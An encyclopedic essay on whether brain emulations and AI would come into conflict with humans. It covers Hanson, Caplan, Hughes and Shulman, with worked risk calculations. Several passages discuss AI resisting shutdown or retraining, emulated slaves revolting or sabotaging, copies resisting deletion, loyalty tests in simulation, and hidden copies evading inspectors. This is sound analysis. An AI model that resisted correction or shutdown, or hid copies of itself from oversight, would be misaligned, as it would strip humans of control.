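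Hanson doesn't think law can restrain everyone, no matter how powerful they are. *When Is “Soon”?* argues that past generations who were alive at the same time managed their conflicts mainly because they had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values. It concedes that the familiar ways of managing conflict seem insufficient if a single machine with unpredictable values suddenly takes over the world.

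### Which reasons need a human-like mind

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, the researcher Katja Grace sorts Hanson's reasons. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that any strong gang faces a stronger one. Law would break only if most of the powerful changed sides together. Anyone a plotter approaches may report the plot, so the risk of exposure grows with each recruit. Even if the plot succeeds, the winners must live in a smaller society with a precedent for robbing minorities. Both deterrents would apply to any agents that could foresee the consequences.

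Compassion and conformity also protect the weak, but may be unique to humans. Grace points out that this weakens Hanson's evidence, because people may leave the elderly alone out of sympathy rather than respect for law. A better test is how society treats people whom most of its members would gladly rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Grace thinks even these groups usually do much better than they would without law, but has not looked into it extensively.

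Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for peace through trade without assuming any human feeling. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own has reason to resist, which gives the company and its government reason to act first. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty against attacking would not solve the problem, since a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue. A legal right against shutdown would not solve it either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it later and it would benefit one side at the other's expense.

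Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Both sides would then gain from every ordinary trade, and an attacker would lose all future trades. Suppose the stronger side gains 10 a year from trade with humans but could instead seize 100 once. At 5 percent interest, 10 a year forever is worth 200 today, so the stronger side does better by keeping the peace. If trade is worth only 2 a year, all future trade is worth 40 today, and the stronger side gains more by attacking.

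The argument therefore works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could keep some value even if machines did every task better, because the machines' time might be worth more elsewhere. That would help little in Hanson's scenario, where employers could make another copy for the price of its hardware. Retired humans would still own land and shares, but an attacker could take those. Trade alone would not deter attackers, who would need another reason to hold back, such as the risk of being punished or of weakening their own property rights.

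| Reason not to attack | Needs a human-like mind? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Little wish to harm others | yes | emulations that keep ordinary motives |
| Sympathy and friendship | yes | regular contact between the groups |
| Fear of punishment | no | many powerful parties, none stronger than the rest together |
| Fear of being the next victim | no | no obvious place for the robbery to stop |
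| Gains from trade | no | humans with something to sell that others can't simply take |
| Risk to one's own property | no | the same courts and banks for both groups |

Emulations could have all six of these reasons, while an AI with no human feelings would have only the last four. This is the best reason to think that emulations would be safer to live alongside than other equally powerful machines. But emulations would also have human resentments and loyalties, so some writers conclude the opposite.

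The two fears in the table depend heavily on how emulations organise themselves. Hanson expects each emulation to trust its copy clan, meaning all the copies of one original person, more than anyone else. He also expects clans to negotiate for their members. If a few hundred clans made up most of the population and each acted as a unit, a plotter would need to win over only a few hundred parties instead of billions. Grace notes that a handful of very powerful agents could organise a takeover far more easily than millions of weaker ones.

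### Hanson's policy of integration

Grace also explains why a clear boundary between two groups is dangerous. If everyone expects others to side with their own kind, an attacker has less reason to fear punishment. And if no other boundary in society is as obvious, people can tell themselves that the robbery won't spread beyond this one minority. Humans might therefore be safer living among many kinds of robots and human-machine hybrids than alongside one uniform population.

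In the 1994 essay, Hanson recommends keeping the boundary between emulations and ordinary people faint by letting them live and work together, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He opposes banishing emulations to space or the seas as a way to avoid shocking people, because separated peoples fight more often. He also opposes taxing emulations especially heavily or treating them as property, because either would give them a common grievance. Emulations owned by other people would also have no property of their own to lose in a revolt. In a footnote, he applies the same advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

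If voters demand action, Hanson would rather politicians tax emulations and copying, and compensate those who lose out, than ban the technology. He notes that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. It might therefore cause some of the resentment that integration is meant to prevent.

The pace of change also matters. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* assumes that robots gain power gradually and obey the law at each step. Hanson argued in 1994 against delaying emulation, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and make the eventual change more sudden. Eckersley and Sandberg also think an earlier start would be safer, because slower processors would make the effects more gradual.

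Hanson expects violence when humans and emulations have separate cities, cultures and laws, and the society he predicts would make integration difficult. Most emulations would live in dense, hot cities that suit humans badly. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would wait nearly three hours for a human to finish a ten-second remark, and io9 expects most emulations to find such conversations excruciating. Friendships between humans and emulations would depend on emulations that ran near human speed, such as retirees. Hanson also expects clans to govern themselves and negotiate the rules for disputes with one another, which might leave humans and emulations with no shared body of law.

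Humans might refuse to integrate in any case. When Hanson asked his law and economics students in 2009 what sort of robots they would want, most preferred weak, low-status ones that were easy to kill. He asked what should happen if he became a robot himself, and they said he should lose all human privileges.

### A "reasonable hope"

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the new world. He writes that emulations "may be reluctant" to rob or exterminate them if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations keep direct social ties to humans. He doesn't say how likely either condition is.

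Caplan directed his objection about the many fast generations at this passage. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a reasonable hope "is quite different from 'don't worry'". Caplan followed up at Econlib by asking whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson repeats the hope but thinks the main danger to humans in the longer run is probably war or revolution within the emulations' own civilisation. Humans could lose their property or lives in such a war even if neither side set out to attack them.

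## The case that human-like minds are what makes conflict likely

Bryan Caplan thinks the reason to fear emulations is that they will be people, which is the same reason Hanson hopes they will leave biological humans alone. In a June 2016 summary on Bet On It, Caplan writes that emulations with human-like minds will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them, but that humans will stay in charge of business and politics if the emulations' minds are robot-like.

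### Docile workers or human ones

Caplan uses "robot-like" to mean docile. He imagines copies of humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. Skenazy's *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (2016) reports that Caplan, debating Hanson in New York that October, said people bred lovable dogs out of fierce wolves and would choose brains to copy in the same spirit. Caplan expects this to happen, so he isn't worried about emulations. He predicts violence only if Hanson is right about their minds.

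The claim that AI without human feelings is unlikely to cause conflict also assumes that the AI would be obedient. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that felt nothing would still have reason to resist its owner if it had goals of its own. In *So Far*, a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Caplan agrees that AI wouldn't be "automatically nice" and expects many governments to build hostile AI on purpose, but he finds this no scarier than the hostile governments that already exist.

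Conflict with human-like emulations might not start immediately. According to Skenazy, Caplan allowed that the first five generations of emulations might keep humans around out of "residual gratitude". That would last about six and a half calendar weeks if a generation takes 25 subjective years and emulations run at 1,000 times human speed. Within a few generations, Caplan expects emulations to have a separate identity and social world. They would also vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and do no work, making them what he calls "true rentiers", people who live on income from property. Caplan thinks these conditions could lead to group conflict, and plausibly to genocide.

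Hanson's own forecasts support part of this. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that emulations will feel gratitude towards humans but not respect, and that those who remember the human era will be socially divided from those who don't. But copying could slow the drift. An employer who keeps a stored copy of someone who grew up among humans can start new workers from it, and each will remember a human childhood no matter how many generations have passed. The drift would speed up once the work changed so much that the stored copy's skills were useless.

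### How 0.5 percent becomes 40 percent

Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, which means taking its property by force or by changing the law. Humans keep their property only if every generation leaves it alone, so the chance of losing it at some point in n generations is

1 − 0.995^n

Caplan puts the result at around 40 percent per calendar year, which requires about 100 generations a year. He doesn't define a generation. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, each generation would last only ten subjective years. Generations of 25 subjective years would require a speed of 2,500 times human. The table keeps the speed at 1,000 times human and changes only the length of a generation.

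| Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 subjective years (a full career) | 10 | 5% |

The annual risk varies eightfold even though the emulations' attitude to humans stays the same. A useful definition would measure how often power passes to emulations who might decide differently from their predecessors. If leaders serve for a whole career, the risk is closer to 5 percent than to 40. But in the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects bosses to run faster than other workers. Leaders running at 10,000 times human speed could fit 100 century-long careers into one year, which would bring the risk back up to 39 percent.

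Longer generations also only delay the danger. At ten generations a year, the total risk still reaches 39 percent after ten calendar years, if the era lasts that long. A 40-year-old who has retired on savings needs them to stay safe for much longer than that.

Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5 percent, which he uses to show how a small risk accumulates. Over 100 generations, a risk of 0.1 percent per generation adds up to about 10 percent, and a risk of 2 percent to 87 percent. In a follow-up at Econlib, he overstates the result by saying that humans are "likely to be wiped out" within a year. A 40 percent chance is less than even, and he calculated the risk of humans losing their property, not their lives. The difference between the two may be small in practice, since humans who had lost their property and couldn't earn wages would need charity to survive.

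### Would each generation carry the same risk?

The formula assumes a known risk that stays the same from one generation to the next. Suppose instead that emulation societies come in two sorts, and nobody knows which sort will develop. In one, the risk is zero in every generation. In the other, it is 1 percent. If the two are equally likely, the average risk for a single generation is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of expropriation over 100 generations is

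½ × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 32%

This is lower than 39 percent because half of the possible societies never rob anyone. For the same average risk, the total is lower when the danger is concentrated in fewer cases. If there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is zero and a 5 percent chance that it is 10 percent per generation, the average is still 0.5 percent, but the total over 100 generations is only 5 percent.

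A long peace would also be evidence that emulations are safe. After 100 peaceful generations in the two-society example, the chance that emulations belong to the safe sort rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the estimated risk for the next generation falls from 0.5 to 0.27 percent, even if the actual risk has not changed. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a similar calculation for rewards that might never arrive, in which someone unsure of the rate of loss should weight each possible rate by its probability.

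Caplan expects the risk to rise instead, because emulations would grow more distant from humans over time. If the risk started at 0.1 percent and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each generation, the cumulative risk over 40 generations would be about 56 percent. His argument therefore depends more on whether hostility grows than on whether the risks are independent.

Emulations would form grudges, ideologies and conspiracies in subjective time, so a faster society would produce more of them per calendar year. Other dangers might not increase with speed. Earthquakes and human elections would be no more frequent per calendar year, and economic upheaval would depend on how fast factories could grow. If the economy doubled every month, each doubling would take 83 subjective years for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, compared with about 15 years for us today. Hanson concludes that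 the world would seem more stable to emulations than ours does to us. But if each doubling carried a 0.5 percent risk, the twelve doublings in a calendar year would carry a total risk of about 6 percent.

Caplan's calculation also leaves out the possibility that institutions become more stable with age. If emulations had respected human property for 500 subjective years, their banks, courts and customs might have come to depend on it. The history of states gives this idea little support. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems last, found that many are fragile when new, then steadier, and then more likely to fail as they lose legitimacy. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models farming societies in the Old World and finds that its largest empires don't last correspondingly longer. In its simulations of large farming plains, the first states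 collapse after about 500 years and their successors after about 200, which is about ten and a half calendar weeks at 1,000 times human speed.

Neither study measures how often states rob a minority, and a state can fall without the new rulers cancelling everyone's property rights. The collapses in the model come from population growth and too few positions for the elite, which may have no close equivalent among emulations. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that centuries of peace would make the next century safer.

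### What Hanson concedes

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson doesn't dispute Caplan's calculation or offer a lower figure. He replies only that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee. The calculation covers the first year, so the shortness of the era doesn't rebut it either.

Caplan (2016) says that Hanson later admitted, during their October debate, to a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant at most 30 percent, and wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30 percent is high. Spread evenly over 40 generations, it allows a risk of up to 0.9 percent in each, nearly twice Caplan's figure, which was for robbing humans rather than killing them. If emulations have human minds, the two economists may not disagree much about how dangerous the first year would be.

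They disagree more about how bad extermination would be. Caplan (2016) reports that he asked Hanson to score several futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the emulation era, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that era begins. Caplan was appalled that Hanson treated imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress, and called such an extinction the worst thing that could ever happen. Hanson answered that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm because the total value of the future is huge. Hanson counts emulations as descendants whose lives matter, while Caplan doubts that they would have any experiences.

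### Would terror make emulations work harder?

Caplan (2016) also argues that humans would enslave emulations. He thinks most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies faced, and without moral or legal barriers they would choose whatever was most profitable. Caplan thinks sympathy is a large part of why employers don't treat workers more harshly today, but he expects people to treat emulations much as they treat videogame characters.

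Hanson's objection in Overcoming Bias starts from the premise that the first scans would destroy the brain. Unless people were killed for their brains, those scanned would be volunteers, who would have to see emulations as people and expect decent treatment. This protects the first emulations better than their later copies, who could be stolen or live under laws the volunteers never foresaw.

Caplan thinks slaves earn their owners much more than free workers would, because free workers can threaten to quit and so claim part of what they produce. In the labour market Hanson describes, competition has already removed most of that share. If an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run and a free one would work for $11,000, owning a slave saves at most $1,000 a year, minus the cost of monitoring. Hanson therefore expects low wages to remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Slavery would be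 very profitable only if fear made emulations produce more.

Caplan thinks pain would make emulations work productively. He argues that employers today can't use pain because their workers would leave, so research on free workers is weak evidence about people who can't quit. His example at Econlib is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. He admits that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

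According to Caplan, past slave owners added rewards to their threats partly because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill nine slaves in ten. Owners of emulations could find out how much an emulation can do by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death incentives to excel. Every later copy would then have to match the result or suffer for it.

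Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* explains why this might fail. A boss who can see each rower on a galley can whip the ones who slacken. If the boss can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrives, wind and weather affect the result so much that a rower gains little by pulling harder. Supervising a captain is harder still, because the captain has to choose a route using information about storms and pirates that the owner doesn't have. The owner can't tell a lazy choice from a sensible one, so he has to give the captain some discretion and some reward for using it well.

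An owner could test copies to learn what a worker is generally capable of, but not whether the worker made the right decision in a particular case. Copies would also diverge as their training and experience differed. Fear makes it harder to think clearly, and angry workers look for ways to do damage that nobody will notice. Hanson expects emulations to do mostly complex work that requires judgment. In another Overcoming Bias post, he says that among many dozens of articles on productivity, he never found one claiming that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs.

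The historical evidence is less decisive. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson estimates that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Owners generally treated artisans and household slaves better than field slaves, which Hanson attributes to their more complex work. Caplan agrees that owners knew less about what artisans could produce, but thinks household slaves did better because people feel more sympathy for those they see every day, which is compatible with Hanson's explanation.

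Hanson has the better argument about creative work. Caplan's best evidence is one programme, which he himself calls "just one example", and most jobs don't produce a single result as easy to recognise as a nuclear explosion. But an owner can deny a worker the right to leave without using torture, and Hanson expects full control to be profitable in some jobs if the law allows it. Copies of one productive slave could fill every such job. If 1 percent of ten billion emulations were slaves, there would be 100 million of them. Hanson's *Age of Em Paperback* (2018) lists new sections on slavery and motivation.

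### Slaves with human minds

In Caplan's scenario, emulations are slaves but docile enough to own safely, while in Hanson's, most are free and so have less reason to revolt. Humans would be in more danger if the law treated emulations as equipment, as Caplan expects, but the emulations had the ambition and resentment of the productive people Hanson expects employers to copy. Being owned would give these emulations a grievance, and they would still be able to act on it.

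Enslaved emulations would also have no property to lose in a revolt. Hanson lists rebellion, escape and sabotage among the costs of slavery, and notes that slaves revolted more often when owners worked them to death. If copies of one person filled an entire occupation, they would have the same temperament and much the same grievances, so a copy that wanted to revolt might reasonably expect the others to agree.

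Human owners would find emulated workers hard to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for what they experienced as about three years, as long as the longest sea voyages of earlier centuries. The fastest managers might work for subjective millennia between checks. A company that waited for human decisions would lose business to one that gave its managers more discretion, so most managers would have to be emulations too. McCluskey expects these managers to sympathise with the workers under them, and is less sure that they would sympathise with humans. Owners would then depend on managers who might join a revolt instead of stopping it.

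Owners would have some protection because emulations are software. Hanson thinks emulations would be easier to monitor than human slaves, and easier to keep from escaping. Owners could also test an emulation's loyalty in simulated situations. An emulation offered a chance to rebel couldn't be sure the chance was real, and Hanson expects this to make emulations especially reliable in unusual situations. An owner could delete a rebel and restore an earlier copy, though that copy would have the same temperament and might also decide to rebel.

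Even without slavery, the short-lived copies in Hanson's scenario might resist deletion. Hanson expects them to treat it as forgetting a few hours of work, because they remember agreeing to the task. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, calls deletion a "huge potential source of conflict", since each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. The review adds that copies with only enough energy and computing time for their task could do little to prevent it. Longer-lived emulations who objected on their behalf would have more time to organise.

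## The case that lost jobs and lost political power would cause conflict

Biological humans could also start a conflict, before any emulation had a grievance. James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut, thinks most people would try to stop emulation if they believed it would lead to the economy Hanson describes. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes called that economy a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a mailing list in March 2006 that he had forecast that economy, not recommended it. The argument that followed appears in Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

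### Hughes's objection

Hughes thought the scenario could come true, and agreed that competition among copies would push wages down if nobody intervened. He doubted that owning shares in the boom would make people accept this. He owned mutual funds himself and still found the prospect frightening. He felt that "unaccountable elites" already controlled his political institutions, and expected gaps in wealth and power to become much wider and harder to correct by voting.

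Hughes wants emulation to stay legal, so he looks for policies that would make it tolerable. He proposes a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying, and labour laws for emulations, including one requiring each to spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on unpaid pursuits of its own. He fears that without such rules, employers would select for workers who never rest, quit or organise. He would also want governments to slow the economy down if it began doubling every couple of weeks.

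The other measures depend on the last one. If the economy doubled every month and a legislature took six months to pass a wage law, the economy would be 64 times as large by the time the law passed.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, whom Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, thinks Hughes saw the scenario as an exaggerated form of present-day capitalism, while Hanson saw it as a reason to rethink the conditions taken for granted under capitalism.

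### How hostile people are now

Hanson expected hostility too. In a 1994 essay, he pointed out that voters already got upset about genetic modification and foreign workers, and asked readers to imagine how voters would react to wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values. In 2009, his students' answers seemed to him more hostile to robots than people are to immigrants, whereas most of the two dozen specialists he had met at a workshop a few days earlier would have accepted capable, high-status robots. This anecdote covers only one class answering a hypothetical question, but it suggests that people who think about such machines for a living may misjudge how everyone else would react to them.

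Surveys on emulation are scarce. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults and found "general opposition" to uploading minds. Respondents read that uploaded people might live longer and use fewer resources, but might no longer be truly human. The question didn't mention copying, jobs or votes, so respondents opposed uploading without hearing about the parts of the scenario that worry Hughes most. Those who saw AI as more threatening also tended to care less about how people treat it, and the survey's definition of AI included "virtual copies of human brains". If the same pattern held for emulations, people might have less sympathy for emulations that competed with humans for work.

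Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, got a warmer response. They showed 128 people a website that used clips from the television series *Upload* and the game *Soma* to tell the stories of two fictional uploaded characters. Participants were slightly favourable to uploading even before they saw the stories. They named staying in touch with loved ones as the main benefit, but worried that the technology would widen the gap between privileged and disadvantaged people.

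Thornton and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies, so the participants may not have been typical. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*) put the same questions about AI to Prolific users and to a nationally representative American sample. Among the Prolific users, 57 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the representative sample. In 2021, 58 percent of a representative sample had supported such a ban.

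The two uploading studies mostly measured how people feel about the technology or about using it themselves. Someone might gladly be scanned on their deathbed and still object to a million copies of a stranger taking jobs in their trade. The surveys make it plausible that a majority would vote for a ban, but they don't measure how many people would break the law or fight to get one.

### What a ban could achieve

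Hanson thinks that without a world government or a strong treaty, a ban would only move the development of emulation to another country. Even under a world government, people might make copies in secret and hide them with encryption. He also thinks delay would increase inequality among emulations. Because hardware would be cheaper by then, the first few dozen people scanned could run fast from the start, gain experience before anyone else, and fill almost every job with billions of their copies.

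His argument is weakest for the first emulation. If producing one takes tens of billions of dollars and thousands of microscopes, only a few governments and companies could do it, and a treaty among a few countries might hold for years. But a working emulation is a file, and anyone who obtains it and enough hardware can run it without scanning a brain.

The timing of a ban also matters. If governments ban emulation before anyone has been emulated, they disappoint some investors and some dying people. Once a million emulations exist, governments have to decide whether those emulations may keep running and whether they may make backups. Emulations would have strong reason to resist a law that might end their lives. If voters demanded a ban only after losing their jobs, it would come when it was most likely to cause conflict.

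### Who would count as poor

Hanson's alternative to a ban is a tax on emulations and copying, which would fall on the poor if each copy counts as a person. Hughes wants to tax the wealthy, whether human or emulation, for the benefit of the majority. When Hanson asked who exactly would pay and who would receive, Hughes replied that the rich would pay the poor.

Hanson thought this too vague to be a policy. People in his scenario may be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied often or seldom, which makes eight classes. Who is poor depends on how one measures poverty. For example, a retired human might have $12,000 a year but need $15,000 to live, while an emulation might earn $1.10 a year, cost $1 a year to run, and belong to a copy clan of ten million who each earn the same.

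| What one compares | Human | Emulation | Who is poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each individual | $12,000 | $1.10 | the emulation |
| Income of each original person, with all copies | $12,000 | $11 million | the human |
| Income as a share of basic needs | 80% | 110% | the human |

Hanson leaned towards counting each copy separately, because copies would soon diverge. He accepted that humans need more to live on, but gave this need less weight for those who had refused to become emulations, since emulations are cheaper to help. Hughes partly agreed, and compared such humans to disabled people who turn down a cure. But he saw a political problem in treating everyone who keeps their body as having chosen a disability. He is surely right, because people who have lost their jobs will not be calmed by hearing that they could have had their brains destroyed and scanned.

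Hughes's proposal could still work despite Hanson's question, because some transfers avoid the difficulty. Emulations with ten cents a year to spare would be a poor tax base, since supporting one human at $15,000 a year would take 150,000 of them. The large incomes would go to the owners of land, power stations and hardware firms, most of whom would be human at first. A tax on the land under the new cities, paid out to humans who had lived on wages, would take nothing from the emulations. Hanson said at the end of the debate that his essay looked only at transfers from emulations to humans, so it didn't consider such a tax. The first serious conflict might then be between humans who owned property and those who had relied on wages.

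### Wage laws and hidden copies

Hughes also wants laws that raise emulations' own pay. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above running costs only if the law kept most emulations from existing. If customers spend $1 billion a year on some kind of work, they can pay a billion workers $1 a year each. With a legal wage of $100 a year and no increase in spending, they can pay only ten million, and the other 990 million are never created.

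Hughes accepts this result. He thinks only existing people have rights, so a law that prevents copies wrongs nobody. He compares it to compulsory schooling, which gave parents less reason to have more children by making children less profitable. Hanson thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living does some good, so he considers the missing 990 million a serious loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. Emulations might agree with Hanson. The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate, expects them to think it moral to copy themselves whenever they can, and immoral for the humans who own the computers to stop them. They could see limits on copying as forced birth control, even if humans considered those limits ordinary labour law.

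Such a law would also be very tempting to break. Hanson imagines an emulation called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Running an emulation costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100. If Smith obeys the law, he pays

10,000 × $100 = $1,000,000 a year

If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays

10,000 × $1 = $10,000 a year

plus whatever it costs to hide the computers. Unless hiding them costs more than $990,000 a year, he saves money by cheating. Ordinary wage laws rely partly on underpaid workers who complain, but Smith's copies want the business to succeed as much as he does.

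A government could try to deter him with fines. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of finding the copies in a given year, the fine would have to exceed $99 million to wipe out the expected gain. If they had an even chance, a fine of about $2 million would be enough. Hanson doubted that regulation could ever raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. In this example, that limit would be $10 a year.

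The temptation depends on how much the law raises the cost of work. Hughes's 30 percent rule would raise it by about 43 percent, because an employer would pay for a full year of computing and get 70 percent of a year's work. The $100 wage would raise it a hundredfold. A government could probably enforce something like the 30 percent rule with ordinary audits, but the rule wouldn't make anyone rich.

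### Policing every computer

To catch Smith, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or they could estimate how many workers each product needs and investigate any firm that reported too few. Either method would fail if one country did not enforce the wage rules, because Smith could send himself there as data and sell his work back. Hanson concluded that wage rules would require global governance to prevent "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed.

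They disagreed about whether this is a reason not to have the rules. Hughes admitted that he sped to work every day but had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeding driver would take far more police than anyone would pay for, but trackers in cars could do it cheaply. Voters would then have to decide whether they really wanted the speed limit. Hughes thought better technology would offer a similar choice about emulations, between more surveillance and more risk.

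The law would be easiest to enforce at the start. If one emulation needs 10,000 of today's AI chips, 10,000 hidden copies would need 100 million chips, which nobody could conceal. Hiding copies would become practical only when hardware is cheap, which is also when wages would fall furthest and voters would most want the law to work.

Inspecting data centres for emulations would be very intrusive. The machines would hold people's minds, so an inspector might have to examine someone's thoughts to find out whether a program was an emulation. Cutting the power to an illegal data centre would stop everyone in it and kill anyone without a backup. An emulation might therefore see a raid as an invasion, even if the inspectors saw it as routine enforcement.

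Governments could also fight over inspections for emulations. A country that depended on cheap emulated labour would lose most of its income if it let inspectors in. If it refused, other governments would have to impose sanctions, use force or give up. They might also go to war over emulations that did not exist. Hughes conceded that the United States had recently weakened its own liberties while "chasing chimerical weapons of mass destruction", and hidden emulations would be harder to rule out than hidden weapons.

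Hughes pointed to Nick Bostrom's more drastic solution, a "singleton", meaning a single top-level decision-maker that can enforce its rules worldwide. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Hughes admitted that most people wouldn't want to live under the last two. People would also have reason to fight for control of any singleton strong enough to find every hidden copy.

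### One person, ten million votes

A society could share its income generously and still fight over who governs. "One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can create millions of new adults before an election. At Hanson's running cost of $1 a year per copy, a candidate could run ten million copies of herself for a day for about $27,000, and all of them would presumably vote for her. A minimum voting age of 18 wouldn't help much, because the copies would have an adult's memories. Even if the law counted only their experience since copying, they could live through 18 subjective years in less than a week at 1,000 times human speed. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises the question of how much of democracy could survive such copying, and how much should.

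Banning copying just before elections would stop the crudest fraud, but emulations would still have a strong claim to most of the votes if they are people and do nearly all the work. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be "superhumanly strong", partly because someone could mass-produce them. Giving each emulation a vote would put humans in a permanent minority, while refusing would leave most of the population without a say, and both situations are familiar causes of revolt.

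Hanson noted in 1994 that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them. Hughes tentatively suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, and compared them to the US Senate and House. He called the whole prospect "very troubling".

Suppose there are eight billion humans and 100 billion emulations, all copied from 1,000 people. Emulations would have 93 percent of the votes in a chamber that gives every body or running copy a vote, but only 1,000 votes out of eight billion in a chamber that gives each original personality one vote. If a law needs both chambers, neither group can rewrite property law or abolish the other's rights on its own. This would guard against a majority that doesn't steal outright but changes the law in its own favor.

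The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, both men expected most copies to diverge into separate people, though Hughes excepted minds that stay closely networked. If the law recognised those copies as separate people, emulations would gain votes in the chamber that protects humans. If it didn't, a copy with centuries of its own experience would still share one vote with 100 million others. Second, deadlock would be much harder on emulations, since those running at 1,000 times human speed would wait a thousand subjective years for a bill that humans held up for one year.

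Another commentator, Giulio Prisco, doubts that society would divide so neatly. He expects people eventually to move between bodies, merge with others and copy themselves as they please, so a typical voter might belong to both groups. But he thinks the first emulations may appear in a society much like today's, and people would have to write the voting rules then.

### Nothing left to withhold

Hughes insists that people have to fight for equality because new technology won't bring it on its own. Workers have usually been able to fight because others needed their labor, so they could strike, and because there were too many of them for a government to ignore at elections or in the streets. In Hanson's economy, a strike by humans would have no effect, since they would already have stopped working. If emulations also outnumbered humans and had the vote, humans could not win an election without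 allies. Humans would still own property, but keeping it would depend on courts and police staffed largely by emulations.

This is a problem for Hughes's remedy. Humans could vote themselves a basic income while they were the majority, but a later majority of emulations could repeal it. Emulations might sincerely promise not to, but nobody could hold them to that promise once they ran the government. Even the two-chamber legislature would protect humans only as long as officials kept enforcing its decisions.

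Humans would have the most power at the beginning, when they still had the jobs, the votes and the army. Those who expected to lose all three would have good reason to limit emulations early and harshly, even if the emulations at that time were friendly. Emulations who expected these limits would have reason to multiply, or hide copies abroad, before the law changed. Even if each side acted only to protect itself, its precautions would look to the other like preparations for an attack.

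## The case that emulation would lead to war between states

A state might use its own emulations to attack or disarm its rivals. In 1994, Hanson saw no particular reason to expect this. An army could copy a trained soldier as cheaply as a firm could copy a trained lawyer, and a soldier with a recent backup wouldn't need to fear death. If the soldier were killed, the army would lose some hardware but keep the soldier's experience and skills. Hanson treats this as the same fall in the price of labour as in every other trade, and sees "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change.

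The cheapness of emulated soldiers is a poor guide to whether war would become more likely, because both sides would have them. If two neighbouring states can each field a hundred times as many troops as before, neither gains an advantage over the other. Hanson thinks the risk depends more on whether attacking costs less than defending, and on how quickly a state can build up its forces relative to economic growth. If an attacker needs ten soldiers to overcome one defender, war is a bad investment whether a soldier costs $100,000 a year or $1. Hanson worries more about the speed of the transition, because he expects abrupt changes to bring more military instability. This is one of his reasons for opposing delay.

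Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, thinks emulation would change the military balance much more than this. He argued with Hanson about it online in 2008 and developed the case in a 2010 paper.

### A national emulation project

In Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), several teams race to sell the first useful emulation. Hanson expected information leaks to keep the leader from getting much more than a year ahead. The country that hosted the leading team might come to dominate the world, as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Shulman replied in the comments that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

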